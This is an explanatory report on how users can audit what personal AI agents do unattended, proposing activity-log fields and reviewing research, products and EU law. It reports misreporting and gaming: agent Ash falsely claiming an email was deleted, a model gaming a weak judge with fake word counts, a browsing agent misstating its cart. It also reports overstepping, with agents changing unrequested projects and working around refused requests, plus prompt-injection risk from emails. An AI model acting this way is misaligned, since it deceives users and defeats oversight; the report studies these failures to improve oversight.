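In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave OpenClaw agents their own real email accounts and invited twenty researchers to try to break the agents over two weeks. One researcher, who was not Ash's owner, shared a made-up password with the agent Ash and asked it to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting email. After the researcher approved a more drastic step, Ash reset its local email setup and claimed the secret was gone.

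The owner then opened the mailbox on the mail provider's website and found the email still there. Ash had only cut off its own access to the account. The owner caught the false claim by checking a counterparty record, which is a record the service keeps of what happened on its side. The experiment was meant to find out what could go wrong, so it doesn't show how often agents make such mistakes.

None of these three papers measured omission, and mail and calendar work has no equivalent of the 0.906 figure from coding sessions. The figure for that work could be quite different. Checking a calendar takes fewer steps than repairing a program, so a short message might cover more of the run.

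### What agents claim about their memory

Personal agents also make claims about themselves, such as having learned a user's habits. Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, checked such claims for Lita, a companion agent they built and ran on Slack with nine colleagues for about a month. Lita stored facts about each person, observations about their habits, and a first-person account of how it was changing. When a new observation resembled an old one, the software was supposed to merge the two and raise the confidence assigned to the result.

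Every entry in the habits and the first-person account kept its initial confidence score of 0.3, because the software compared entries by splitting them into words at the spaces, and the Japanese entries had no spaces. The store of habits had room for only a few entries per person, so it discarded 296 of its 402 observations.

The participants had little way of noticing that the store behind Lita's understanding of their interests had lost almost three quarters of its observations. On average, they rated that understanding at 50% of the scale. They rated Lita's memory of past conversations at 67%, which was fair, because the store of facts worked. Only one of the nine participants agreed that Lita was changing through its conversations.

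Participants could ask Lita to list what it currently remembered about them, but not what it had discarded. Only the developers could read the write logs and source code, which contained the evidence. Even the developers wrote their questions about Lita's character four months before their audit found the fault.

Ikeda and Ishikawa studied one agent with nine users, and because the questionnaire was anonymous, they could not compare anyone's ratings with that person's stored data. A midpoint rating is also hardly an endorsement. Still, the difficulty applies to any agent with persistent memory. A user can ask the agent for a birthday to test whether it remembers, but cannot find out this way whether it has dropped most of what it noted about them, or when a stored fact changed. Shambaugh asked for the history of MJ Rathbun's personality file for the same reason.

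### Training agents to report honestly

The reports in these studies came from models whose main job was to complete a task. Researchers at OpenAI have tried giving the model a separate incentive to be honest, a method described in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026). After answering, the model writes a "confession" in which it lists the instructions its answer should have followed, says whether it followed them, and notes any doubts or judgment calls. In training, the confession is rewarded only for honesty and doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated on the task loses nothing by admitting it.

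The researchers expect models to report honestly because doing so is usually easier than lying convincingly. A model that has cheated can point to where it did so, and a judge can check an admitted fault more easily than search a whole answer for hidden ones.

One experiment used a deliberately weak judge that was bad at counting words. The model had to write sentences of prescribed lengths, and it learned to put "(12)" after sentences that did not have twelve words. The judge became worse at catching failures as training went on. The same judge also graded the model's confessions, yet their accuracy in these cases rose to nearly 100%. In a later analysis, on tests unlike the training tasks, the trained model was more likely to admit that its bad behaviour had broken an instruction. Before training, it more often said it was unsure.

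Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) later extended the idea to agents in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*. They trained agents to call a reporting tool when covertly misbehaving. After this training, far fewer successful attacks went undetected.

Confessions are a credible way to address false reports. They are most relevant to overstated success, because a confession has to cover each instruction separately and can't just call the whole task "done". A personal agent could write one after every background run, including the runs that now produce no report.

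The case for confessions is weaker when the model admits nothing. A judge can check an admitted fault directly, but it has to examine the whole run to verify that there were no others. Barak and colleagues also found that models confess less reliably when they have broken an instruction out of confusion. They warn that a model may answer a confession's questions honestly without revealing a problem that nobody thought to ask about. Many side actions could go undisclosed for this reason, particularly during a heartbeat, when the instructions are vague.

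A confession may also be incomplete after a long background run. The confessing model can draw on everything in its context, but compaction may have removed the instruction it broke. Yue says this is how her agent lost the order to wait for her approval. If she had not been there to bring it up, even an honest confession might have left the order out.

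## What should an activity log record?

The software writes each entry in an activity log while the agent works, so the log, unlike a confession, doesn't depend on what is still in the model's context. It should record what people want to know when they return: what the agent did and on whose instruction, which data it used, who else received something, what it now remembers, and what they can still undo.

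*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed activity logs before today's personal agents appeared, along with agent identifiers and real-time monitoring. The logs would record certain inputs and outputs, and could have categories for tool use, internal reasoning and memory management. Providers and the services that agents use would keep the logs, mainly so that investigators could trace harm to its source. Users checking on their own agents need much of the same information, organized to answer their own questions.

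### The fields

| What the user wants to know | Field | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the agent start? | Trigger | The timer, event or message that started the run |
| On whose instruction did it act? | Authority | The permission it used, the standing instructions in force, and any approval |
| Which data did it use? | Data read | Each email, file, web page or stored memory that entered the context |
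| What did it do? | Tool call | The tool, its arguments, and the result or error |
| Who else received something? | Recipient | Every person, service and company that data went to |
| What does it now remember? | Memory change | The text before and after, and the source of the new text |
| Did it tell me? | Notification | The message it sent, or the text the software suppressed and why |
| What did it cost? | Cost | Model use, purchases and fees |
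| Can I undo it? | Reversal | The step that restores the earlier state, any deadline, or a note that there is none |

The log's record of authority needs several parts because an agent can have permission to do something it wasn't asked to do. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about the permissions they give agents. One had given an agent access to an entire workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. If a log recorded only the permission, those extra changes would look authorized. The software can record which permission a call used and which standing instructions applied, but it can't observe which instruction the model was following. The agent can give a reason, which the log should label as the agent's own statement.

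The log should also include calls that failed or that the user refused. Another interviewee refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued with a different method. He couldn't tell whether the new method stayed within the limits he had set. A single list of the refusals and the later calls would have let him check.

The log should record the service's response as the result of an action, not the agent's description of that response. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a study participant who used a web-browsing agent to order a pizza with two side dishes. The agent reported in its step-by-step text that it had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

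Recipients include more than the people an agent writes to. The model provider receives whatever enters the model's context, and a calendar service may email every guest when the agent moves a meeting. The software often has to prepare for an action to be reversible. It can restore an overwritten file only if it saved a copy first, and a deleted email may be recoverable only until the mail service empties the trash.

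### Runs that did nothing

An idle run needs an entry because the user can't otherwise tell it from a run that crashed or that the software skipped.

*An Agentic Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention System for Personalized Sleep Support* (Rezaee and Boccagno, 2026) describes a test of an agent that reviewed one author's sleep and activity data every day and could adjust reminders on his phone. In one of its eight runs over a week, the agent added a reminder to take an afternoon walk. It changed nothing in the other seven. Every run left a record of the data reviewed, any missing data, the decision, and any errors. These records helped the researchers distinguish runs in which the agent decided against a change from runs that failed.

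The agent wrote those records itself, so a run that crashed early might have left none. Software can avoid this by opening an entry before it first calls the model and closing it when the run ends. An entry that was never closed then indicates a crash. A skipped run needs only a line giving the reason, such as an empty checklist. The interface can combine a day's 48 entries into "46 checks found nothing, 2 skipped", so the user doesn't have to read each one.

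### One night with two heartbeats

Suppose Anna has limited her agent to two heartbeats a night, at 01:00 and 05:00. Her checklist has two items: look for urgent mail and fix clashes in her calendar. The agent may read and send email and edit her calendar. As in OpenClaw, the software discards the agent's final message if it is short and includes the code word for "nothing to report".

At 01:00 the agent finds nothing. At 05:00 there are twelve new emails. In one of them her colleague Tom Reed says he has a clash on Thursday, asks to move their budget review to 15:00, and adds that afternoons have always suited her better. The agent stores this as a preference, moves the meeting and writes to Tom. The log begins with an entry for each run:

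| Field | 01:00 run | 05:00 run |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Heartbeat timer | Heartbeat timer |
| Authority | Checklist, both items; permission to read mail and calendar | Checklist, both items; permission to read and send mail and edit calendar; no approval requested |
| Data read | List of unread mail (empty); calendar for the week | List of unread mail; 12 emails in full; calendar for Thursday |
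| Tool calls | 2, both successful | 17, all successful |
| Recipients | Model provider | Model provider, Tom Reed, Priya Shah |
| Memory change | None | One fact added |
| Notification | Suppressed: code word only | Suppressed: code word with 57 characters of text, "Moved Thursday's budget review to 15:00 at Tom's request." |
| Cost | 3 model calls, 12,000 tokens, $0.01 | 18 model calls, 162,000 tokens, $0.16 |
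| Reversal | Nothing to reverse | See calls 15 to 17 |
| Status | Completed | Completed |

Each tool call also has its own entry. These are the entries for the 05:00 run, with the twelve emails grouped to save space:

| Call | Tool and arguments | Result | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List unread mail | 12 messages | None needed |
| 2–13 | Read messages 1 to 12 | Full text of each; message 7 is from Tom Reed | None; the model provider has received the text |
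| 14 | Read calendar, Thursday | Budget review, 10:00; guests Tom Reed and Priya Shah | None needed |
| 15 | Add to memory: "Anna prefers meetings in the afternoon" | Saved; no earlier entry on this subject | Delete the entry |
| 16 | Move budget review from 10:00 to 15:00 | Calendar service confirmed the move and sent updates to both guests | Move it back, which sends a second update |
| 17 | Send email to Tom Reed: "Thursday at 15:00 works for Anna." | Mail service accepted the message | None; Anna can send a correction |

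The agent wrote a sentence about the meeting, but the software discarded it along with the code word. Even if Anna had received it, she would not have learned about the stored preference or the email to Tom. Whether the agent overstepped is debatable. Anna's checklist covers clashes in her own calendar, and this clash was in Tom's, but her permissions allowed the change. With the checklist and the permissions in the log entry, Anna can decide for herself.

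She shouldn't have to read 19 tool calls over breakfast. The software can turn the entries into a short digest:

> **23:00 to 07:00.** Two runs, both completed. The agent sent you no message about them.
>
> - Emailed Tom Reed: "Thursday at 15:00 works for Anna." This cannot be recalled.
> - Moved Thursday's budget review from 10:00 to 15:00. Tom Reed and Priya Shah received updates. *Undo*
> - Remembered "Anna prefers meetings in the afternoon", from an email by Tom Reed. You have not confirmed this. *Keep or delete*
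> - Read 12 emails and your calendar. *Show list*
> - Cost: $0.17

Fixed rules are enough to produce this digest, which lists the actions Anna can't reverse, then those she can, then what the agent only read. A language model would write more gracefully, but it might leave something out, as agents' own reports do. It would also read text from strangers, and one of the emails could contain a hidden instruction to omit an entry.

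### Where a stored fact came from

The stored preference may affect Anna for longer than anything else the agent did that night. Tom said that she prefers afternoons, which suited him, but Anna never said so herself. If the memory doesn't record who said it, the agent may move other meetings to the afternoon for months, and Anna will have no way to find out why.

*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested for a similar confusion, between what an assistant had proposed and what its user had accepted. In one example, the assistant offers to decline future sales pitches without asking. The user agrees in one version of the conversation and changes the subject in the other. When a sales pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it without asking only if the user agreed.

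The researchers built 160 such scenarios and ran them on several memory systems and on two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. When these two agents stored a proposal that the user had never accepted, they recorded it as confirmed information or a fact about the user in 86% to 100% of cases, depending on the agent and the model. Turning memory on also made them 4 to 14 percentage points more likely to carry out such proposals. The researchers wrote the synthetic conversations to test this distinction, so the figures don't show how often agents make this mistake in daily use. But the results mean that an auditor cannot take a fact in an agent's memory as evidence that the user agreed to it.

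The proposed fix is a ledger that records who proposed an arrangement, whether the user accepted it, where it applies, and which part of the conversation supports it. The software checks the ledger before consequential actions. With one memory system, this reduced unauthorized actions from 30% to 9% for one model and from 44% to 8% for another. The check before acting is important because agents often failed to use evidence they had. When they had the whole conversation available, the relevant passage was accessible in 71% of their errors.

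A simple yes or no for acceptance would lose information. In WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the researchers found that users accepted 41.3% of the assistant's proposals only implicitly and did not respond to 24.3%. The log should therefore keep a pointer to what the user actually said, so that a person can judge it later. With these fields, the entry for Anna's preference would look like this:

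| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Text | "Anna prefers meetings in the afternoon" |
| Written | 05:00 run, call 15 |
| Source | Message 7, sentence about afternoons |
| Whose claim | Tom Reed, about Anna |
| Accepted by Anna | No; she has not seen it |
| Applies to | All meetings |
| Replaces | Nothing |

The software can record which emails were in the model's context, but not which sentence led the model to store a fact. It can require the model to quote the sentence, then check that the quotation appears in one of those emails. This check rules out an invented source, but it doesn't prove that the sentence was the reason.

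Research on agent memory covers these fields unevenly. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) classified 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. Of these, 153 dealt with provenance, meaning a stored item's source, time and processing. Only 88 dealt with auditing an item's use, 72 with what authorizes it to influence an action, and 27 with rolling back its effects. The survey searched specifically for work on these neglected subjects, so the subjects' share of the whole literature may be even smaller. The paper argues that an agent should be able to account for what it knew, when it knew it and why it acted, and that someone should be able to find and repair the damage if a stored item turns out to be wrong.

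Finding that damage requires linking each memory to the actions that followed. Developers lack this link too. *MemoSync* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) interviewed twelve developers who use coding agents, and eleven said they could not tell whether the agent had used, ignored or misapplied a particular memory. One opened his agent's memory during the study and found more than a thousand lines.

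After each turn, MemoSync audits the work in a separate copy of the conversation. The audit determines whether each memory shaped the result, was violated, did not apply, or had no visible effect. MemoSync also labels each verdict by its source, either this audit or the working agent's own citations. In one example, a stored rule requires prices in whole cents, and the audit catches the agent entering 12.5 for an order of $12.50.

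In a trial with 132 people, the match between what the agent stored and what participants wanted it to store was 88% with MemoSync, 78% with automatic memory and 66% with a shared text file. Participants reported no extra workload. But MemoSync also has people approve memories before it saves them, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of the audit, and nobody is there to approve memories when an agent runs at 05:00. The verdicts are also judgments generated by a model, so a log can include them but should keep them separate from what the software recorded.

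The software can provide a more basic link without a model by listing the memories that were in the context for each action. If Anna deletes the preference in March, she can check every meeting that the agent moved while the preference was in its context, though it will have moved some of them for other reasons.

Memory can also change in runs that involve no task. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) examined the code of twelve open-source projects for personal agents. OpenClaw has an optional job called "dreaming" that consolidates recently used memories into a lasting file without telling the user. Another assistant, Sentient, merges duplicates and resolves contradictions while the user is idle. A merged memory needs links to all its sources, or the merge will erase its provenance.

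GAIA counts only the user's own statements as evidence about the user, while Miru, a companion app, also stores the model's impressions. The log therefore needs to distinguish the user's statements from other people's claims and from the model's inferences.

### What people ask for and what they read

In a survey that Salerno and colleagues ran after their interviews, 107 practitioners answered questions on permissions. Of these, 57.9% wanted persistent information or audit logs and 45.8% wanted to see what the agent had accessed. One interviewee wanted a visual map of the folders an agent had visited and the files it had seen there. But 42.1% said they sometimes skip or cut short their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. The participants work with software and volunteered for a study about agents, so typical users of personal agents may want less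 information.

Some users prefer not to monitor their agents. Feng and colleagues also interviewed ten women who had built or modified AI companions, most of which they regarded as romantic partners. One went to considerable trouble to set up email for her companion so that it could write to pen pals and keep the letters private from her. It is unclear from the interview whether she later read any. Another said she rarely interfered with what her companion wrote, but when it revealed her occupation in a forum post, she asked it to delete and revise the post. A third made her companion's access read-only after it altered files on her computer. A log can still help after incidents like the last two, even if nobody normally reads it.

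People may read a record of an agent's work and still miss an error in it. In three studies, each with twelve employees of a large technology company, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested how well people could check an agent's work from a record of its steps. One early task was to compare the prices of annual passes and daily tickets to an aquarium. In six of twelve attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants who were given an estimate noticed.

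The second study compared different ways of summarizing the record. Participants recognized 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks also differed between designs, which may explain part of the gap. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

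For the final study, the researchers built a new display that linked requirements and assumptions to the detailed record. Participants judged 77.1% of answers correctly, compared with 72.9% using the original display, and those who spotted an error took about 230 seconds instead of 271. But participants who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.82 out of 7 compared with 3.64. With so few participants, the size of this effect is very uncertain. Still, log designers risk creating a tidy display that reassures people without making them better at finding mistakes.

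Anna's task is somewhat different from that of the participants, who had to decide whether an answer was right, which can require doing the research again. She only has to recognize an email she didn't ask for, and she can do that at a glance if the digest puts it near the top. The studies support organizing a digest by what changed rather than by the agent's steps, and marking what Anna has not confirmed. A row of green ticks would be a bad idea. Participants also wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find, so the digest should include failures such as "could not open 2 attachments".

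### Log everything, or only what matters?

Chan and colleagues left open how much detail a log should contain and suggested that it might cover only actions above a certain significance. For personal agents, the main advantage of a short log is privacy. It also gives the user less to read, but a digest of a full log can do the same without discarding anything.

One reason to keep a full log is that it is easy. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can design AI agents, unlike human agents, to record their activities automatically and in detail. Storage is a minor obstacle. At 240 tool calls a day and about a kilobyte per entry, a year's log would take up less than 90 megabytes. Saving the full context of every heartbeat would take roughly 7 gigabytes a year, assuming 48 heartbeats a day of 100,000 tokens each, which still fits on a cheap memory card.

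The disagreement is about whether software can tell at the time which actions will matter. A fixed rule can identify many consequential actions by type, such as sending a message, paying, deleting, changing a permission or writing to memory. Reads are harder to classify. When the agent opened Tom's email, the call looked just like the other eleven, and it became important only because of what the agent later stored and did. In the heartbeat experiments, too, the false claim entered through an ordinary read. If a model decided which reads to record, the log would have the same gaps as the self-report.

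A reasonable compromise is to record every call but not all the content. For an email the agent read, the log can keep just the sender, the time and an identifier, because Anna can open the original in her mailbox. Web pages can change, so the software should keep a copy of them for a few weeks. The log needs the full text of anything the agent sent or changed.

Even a complete list of tool calls can miss actions. If the agent runs a script, the log entry contains the command and its output, but the script may have contacted ten websites without printing anything. To see those connections, an auditor needs a record from the operating system or the network.

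### What the log exposes

A detailed log can expose secrets, because tool arguments and results can contain passwords, access tokens and one-time login codes. The software should replace known credentials with a label before it writes each entry, since removing them later may leave copies in backups. Automatic filters will still miss some secrets, such as a password that a friend mentions in an ordinary email.

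Much of the content also belongs to other people, such as the twelve senders who wrote to Anna and may not have expected their messages to be logged. Chan and colleagues note that data protection law may treat agent logs as personal data. They also warn that as agents take over more of a person's activities, information about the agent becomes information about the person, which governments or providers could use for surveillance. An employer or a controlling partner with access to Anna's log could also use it to monitor whom she writes to, what she buys and when she sleeps.

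It is hard to decide how long to keep the log. Some harm appears late, so Chan and colleagues suggest that logs may have to outlast the agent. But they also describe business customers who pay for services that keep no logs, or keep them only briefly. At the time, Google's "no logging" option retained logs for 72 hours. No single period suits every entry. Copies of web pages can be deleted after a few weeks, but the provenance of a stored fact has to be kept for as long as the agent keeps that fact or any memory derived from it.

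Deletion needs care for the same reason. If Anna deletes the preference but the log keeps its text, the preference is still stored. In several projects that Feng and colleagues examined, a deleted or replaced memory stays in storage, sometimes until a retention period ends. An activity log could erase the text and keep a short note that Anna deleted a memory on that date.

The log brings together mail, calendar, purchases and contacts, so a thief would find it more convenient than the mailbox. The exposed OpenClaw control pages show that personal agents can leave such material open to the internet. Encryption helps if someone steals the computer, but less if an intruder controls the agent while the log is unlocked. The agent's ordinary file tools should therefore have no access to the log. Otherwise, an attacker could email the agent instructions to edit the log or send it to a stranger.

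Courts can also demand existing records. In a divorce or a dispute with an employer, the other side might ask for Anna's log, and if her agent is hosted, the request could go to the provider. The log could also help her, for example by showing that the agent sent a message while she was asleep. She can limit what is available by setting a retention period in advance, but deleting entries once a dispute has begun may be illegal.

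Someone who checks the log for Anna rarely needs all of it. Chan and colleagues propose limiting both how much detail people can see and how many records they can open. Anna's helper could start with the times, tools and recipients, and ask her for the text of an entry only when something looks wrong. For the night in the example, they would open one email out of twelve.

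## What do current products show their users, and what does the law require?

Anna's log is an invented example. Real products show their users parts of such a record. Local agents generally show more than hosted ones, as long as the user can find and read a transcript. Users may have a legal right to some of the rest, depending on where they live and who holds the data.

### Comparing the products

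The table compares OpenAI's dots with three agents that keep records on the user's own computer: OpenClaw, Hermes (an open-source agent from Nous Research) and Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent). "Unconfirmed" means the feature may or may not exist.

| Test | Dots (December 2026) | OpenClaw (July 2026) | Hermes (spring 2026) | Claude Code (early 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each background run | Activity view shows background work; unconfirmed whether it lists every run | In transcripts, possibly without idle heartbeats | Saved output for each scheduled job | Unconfirmed |
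| Tool calls | Live view of the dot's computer; list of past calls unconfirmed | In transcripts | In a session database | In transcripts |
| Data read | Unconfirmed | Tool results in transcripts | Tool results in the database | Tool results in transcripts |
| Memory changes | Summary of current memory, which may be incomplete | Current files; edits in transcripts | Current files; edits in the database | Current files; edits in transcripts |
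| Suppressed runs | Unconfirmed | Hidden in the chat; transcripts may keep them | Saved on disk but not sent | Unconfirmed |
| Export | Conversations and account data; background runs unconfirmed | User can copy the files | Export command | User can copy the files |
| Retention | Unconfirmed | Depends on the user's setup | Depends on the user's setup | 30 days by default |
| Who can delete it | User can delete chats; other records unconfirmed | Anyone who controls the machine, possibly including the agent | Anyone who controls the machine, possibly including the agent | Anyone who controls the machine, possibly including the agent |

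When a scheduled job has nothing to report, Hermes handles it better than OpenClaw does. Hermes sends no message but still saves the output in a folder on the user's machine, where the user can check it later. The saved output is the agent's own text, so a user who wants to know which tools the agent called has to look in the session database.

Google is working on a record of agent actions for ordinary users. *Google is adding a dedicated Chrome history tab* (Cubbins, 2026) reports that the company was testing a Gemini tab in Chrome's history page in August. The tab logs actions such as downloading files and filling in passwords. The history page is a sensible place for it because people already know where to find their browser history. But the tab would probably miss anything an agent does outside the browser, such as reading mail through a direct connection to the mail service.

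Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version of Microsoft's assistant, has an audit log that lists the files accessed in each interaction. Microsoft's standard retention period is 180 days. The log is for the employer's administrators, and ordinary employees can't search it. Amazon lets Alexa users review and delete recordings and transcripts of what they said to the device. That history is organized around spoken requests, so it may not help users much in checking what Alexa+ later did on its own.

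For Google's Gemini Spark and Meta's Muse, the answers to all eight questions are unconfirmed. Both could have good logs, but a buyer who cares about them should ask for sample records of background runs, including one that found nothing, before connecting a mailbox.

### What dots show

Ortiz reports that OpenAI announced the new activity view on 2 December as part of a redesigned mobile app, and that users can monitor, stop or redirect a dot's background work from it. This is more useful than watching the dot's cloud computer, since the user doesn't have to know when to look. Its value for an audit depends on what it still shows about a task after the task ends, because a person asking about last Tuesday needs to see finished jobs as well as current ones.

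OpenAI's memory controls have a similar limit. According to OpenAI's description in June, the memory summary may omit some details and sources that the memory can draw on. Users can correct an entry or select "Don't mention this again". The second option makes ChatGPT refer to the information less but leaves the original source in place, so a user who selects it for an old address might reasonably believe that the address has been deleted when it has not.

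ChatGPT can also list sources below a response, such as a past chat, a file or an email from a connected account. This gives even nontechnical users provenance information, but only when there is a response. If a dot reads an email at night and writes nothing to the user, there is no response to list the email under.

Users also can't assume that everything a dot reads is saved to memory. Information from connected apps may help personalize ChatGPT, depending on the user's settings, but OpenAI noted in August that some sources, app calls and research workflows prevent ChatGPT from saving new memories. The memory summary is therefore a poor way to find out what an agent has read.

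ChatGPT's cloud browser keeps its own history. When OpenAI introduced signed-in browsing for ChatGPT Work in August, before dots existed, it said in its *ChatGPT — Release Notes* that users could delete this history for one site or all sites at any time. This is good for privacy, but someone else with access to the account, such as a controlling partner, could also give the agent a task and then delete the traces. OpenAI also lets users export the conversations and data associated with their account. Exporting them before deleting anything is an easy precaution, though the export may not cover background runs.

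### Approvals and checks before a dot acts

Dots are subject to OpenAI's separate check before sensitive actions, its monitoring system, and limits that the user sets in advance on what the dot can do alone. The user sets some of these limits through a feature that OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) calls Custom Rules. Some actions require the user's approval. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot notices that a recently bought television is now $300 cheaper, looks up the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

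These controls can prevent harm, which no log can do, and they also produce evidence. A record of approvals would show what the dot proposed, when it asked and how the user answered, but it would cover much less than everything important the dot did.

Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) describes the sign-in procedure that OpenAI introduced on 2 December. The dot asks to sign in, the user checks the address and approves a saved login, and the dot signs in. With the password manager 1Password, the model doesn't see the password. The dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies.

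Suppose Anna approves a sign-in to her electricity supplier on Monday. On Wednesday night, her dot goes back to the site and reads two years of bills. The approval record has a single entry, dated Monday. An activity log would also list Wednesday's visit and every bill the dot opened. Anna may be happy about the visit, but she can't judge it from the approval record.

A record of approvals also shows little about results. If Anna approves a refund request and the store's website rejects the form, the record shows her approval, but she gets no refund.

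The more freedom Anna gives her dot, the fewer approvals there will be. If she gets tired of being asked about calendar changes and allows them all, later changes won't appear in her approval record. A dot's read-only proactive research needs no approval, since asking before each read would defeat its purpose.

The separate check may provide better evidence than the approvals. It has to examine the actions in its scope whether or not the user is told about them, so a list of its decisions would include actions it allowed without asking the user. The list would still omit ordinary reads. It is unconfirmed whether users can see these decisions. If OpenAI already stores them, adding them to the activity view would be a fairly small change.

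OpenAI has more extensive tools for its own staff. Its post for developers about running persistent agents inside the company lists automatic review, a separate identity for each agent, and observability, which means recording what software does so that people can investigate it. Separate identities are particularly useful because they let records in other systems distinguish an agent from the employee it works for.

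### OpenClaw's missing heartbeat records

OpenClaw's defaults make heartbeats easy to overlook, because a heartbeat creates no background task record, while an isolated scheduled job does. This distinction makes sense to a programmer because the two run in different parts of the software, but to a user both are things the agent did while they were away.

The default delivery target, "none", also keeps heartbeat alerts off outside channels. Under "visibility controls", the documentation says that alerts are on by default and only the "nothing to report" acknowledgments are off. Those controls determine which messages OpenClaw would send, while the delivery target determines where they go. A user who checks only the visibility settings could therefore expect alerts on WhatsApp that won't arrive.

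OpenClaw's settings for silencing heartbeats differ in whether the agent still runs. If the user sets the target to "none", the agent still wakes up, reads mail and can change files. If the user turns off only alerts, the heartbeat can still run, but OpenClaw withholds the alert. If the user turns off alerts, acknowledgments and the status indicator, OpenClaw skips the heartbeat and doesn't call the model.

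OpenClaw has a command that shows only the last heartbeat event. At the default interval of 30 minutes, an agent can have 16 heartbeats during an eight-hour night, and the user has to look for the other 15 in the session transcript. OpenClaw says the transcript "can still contain" heartbeat turns that the chat history hides, but that wording doesn't guarantee they will be there, and a change in February 2026 was meant to remove idle turns from the transcript. Users who depend on the transcript should let a heartbeat run and check that it appears.

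The available settings help only partly. A user can choose a delivery channel and turn on acknowledgments, but an acknowledgment shows only that a run happened, not its tool calls. Another setting sends the model's reasoning as a separate message, which may explain why an agent raised an alert. But the reasoning is also text from the model, and OpenClaw warns that it can reveal more internal detail than the user wants, especially in a group chat.

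A better default would be to create a task record for every heartbeat, linked to its tool calls. OpenClaw already labels each skipped run with a reason, and it could include those labels in the list of task records without sending the user extra messages.

### What developers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) is the most systematic survey of what agent developers publish, and it covers 30 agents. Its researchers used public information and asked the developers for corrections. They checked eight safety-related items for each agent and found no public information for 135 of the 240 items (56%).

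The gaps are largest for test results. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, the developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclose no internal safety test results, and 23 agents have no data from outside testing. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* reports that, of the 13 agents the researchers consider to be at the frontier of autonomy, only four have developers who disclose any safety evaluation of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

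Public information about many enterprise agents also doesn't make clear whether anyone can monitor individual runs, according to the researchers quoted in Digital Commerce 360 (2026). This is surprising because business customers have compliance departments that ask for this kind of monitoring. The finding covers only what is publicly disclosed, so some of these products may well have the feature and describe it only to paying customers.

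The Index found that users have few opportunities to intervene once a browser agent has started a task. It rates these agents at levels 4 and 5 on a five-level scale of autonomy, where the user approves actions or just observes. Users who have less chance to intervene during a task depend more on a record of it afterwards.

Most of the agents also don't tell other people or websites by default that they are AI. This matters for auditing as well as honesty, because if a shop's records show only that Anna's account placed an order, neither she nor the shop can tell from those records whether Anna or her agent placed it.

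The Index describes the market at the end of 2025, before dots and Muse existed, and its safety items mostly cover evaluation and risk management. It did not test whether an ordinary user could reconstruct what an agent did during a background run. Nobody seems to have tested this across products, though it would not be hard. A tester could give each agent the same mailbox, let it run overnight, and compare what its user can see in the morning with what the mail server recorded.

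### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logs only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must help identify risks, monitor the system after its release, and monitor its operation. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organizations or professionals who use the system. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change these periods.

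These duties were originally set to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, provisionally agreed to postpone them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery and medical devices.

An assistant that handles its owner's mail and calendar is unlikely to be high-risk on either date. Annex III lists uses such as selecting job applicants, assessing creditworthiness, grading students and deciding on public benefits. The classification depends largely on what the provider intends the system for. The recruitment category is aimed at software that employers use to select applicants, not at agents like Botero's that apply for jobs on their owner's behalf.

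Using a personal agent for work can change what the law requires. If the owner of a small company has an agent rank job applicants, that use is on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses. Under Article 25, someone who changes the purpose of a general system so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's duties, including logging. Few people who ask an assistant to sort CVs will know this.

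Even a high-risk classification would not help Anna much. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional activities, so she would have no duty to keep logs. Articles 12, 19 and 26 also give her no right to read the provider's logs, which are mainly meant to help companies and regulators monitor the system.

Article 50 of the Act does cover consumer assistants. From 2 August 2026, providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. This could help Tom Reed if Anna's agent starts a conversation with him. It is less clear whether a single email that the agent sends in Anna's name counts as direct interaction.

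### The right of access under the GDPR

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, is probably the most useful legal tool for a user in Europe. It has applied since May 2018 and covers any company that decides why and how to process someone's personal data, whether or not AI is involved. Dots are now available in the European Economic Area, so personal subscribers there can use Article 15 to ask OpenAI about them.

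The user can request a copy of their data and an explanation of why the company processes it, who receives it and how long the company will keep it. If the data came from someone else, the company must also give any available information about the source. Anna could use this to ask where her supposed preference for afternoon meetings came from. The company normally has one month to respond, can take two more for complex requests, and usually can't charge a fee.

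Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice make the right of access more useful for auditing agents. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the court decided that people can generally demand the names of the actual recipients of their data, and that a company can't choose to list only categories such as "advertisers". A user whose agent shares data with several services needs those names.

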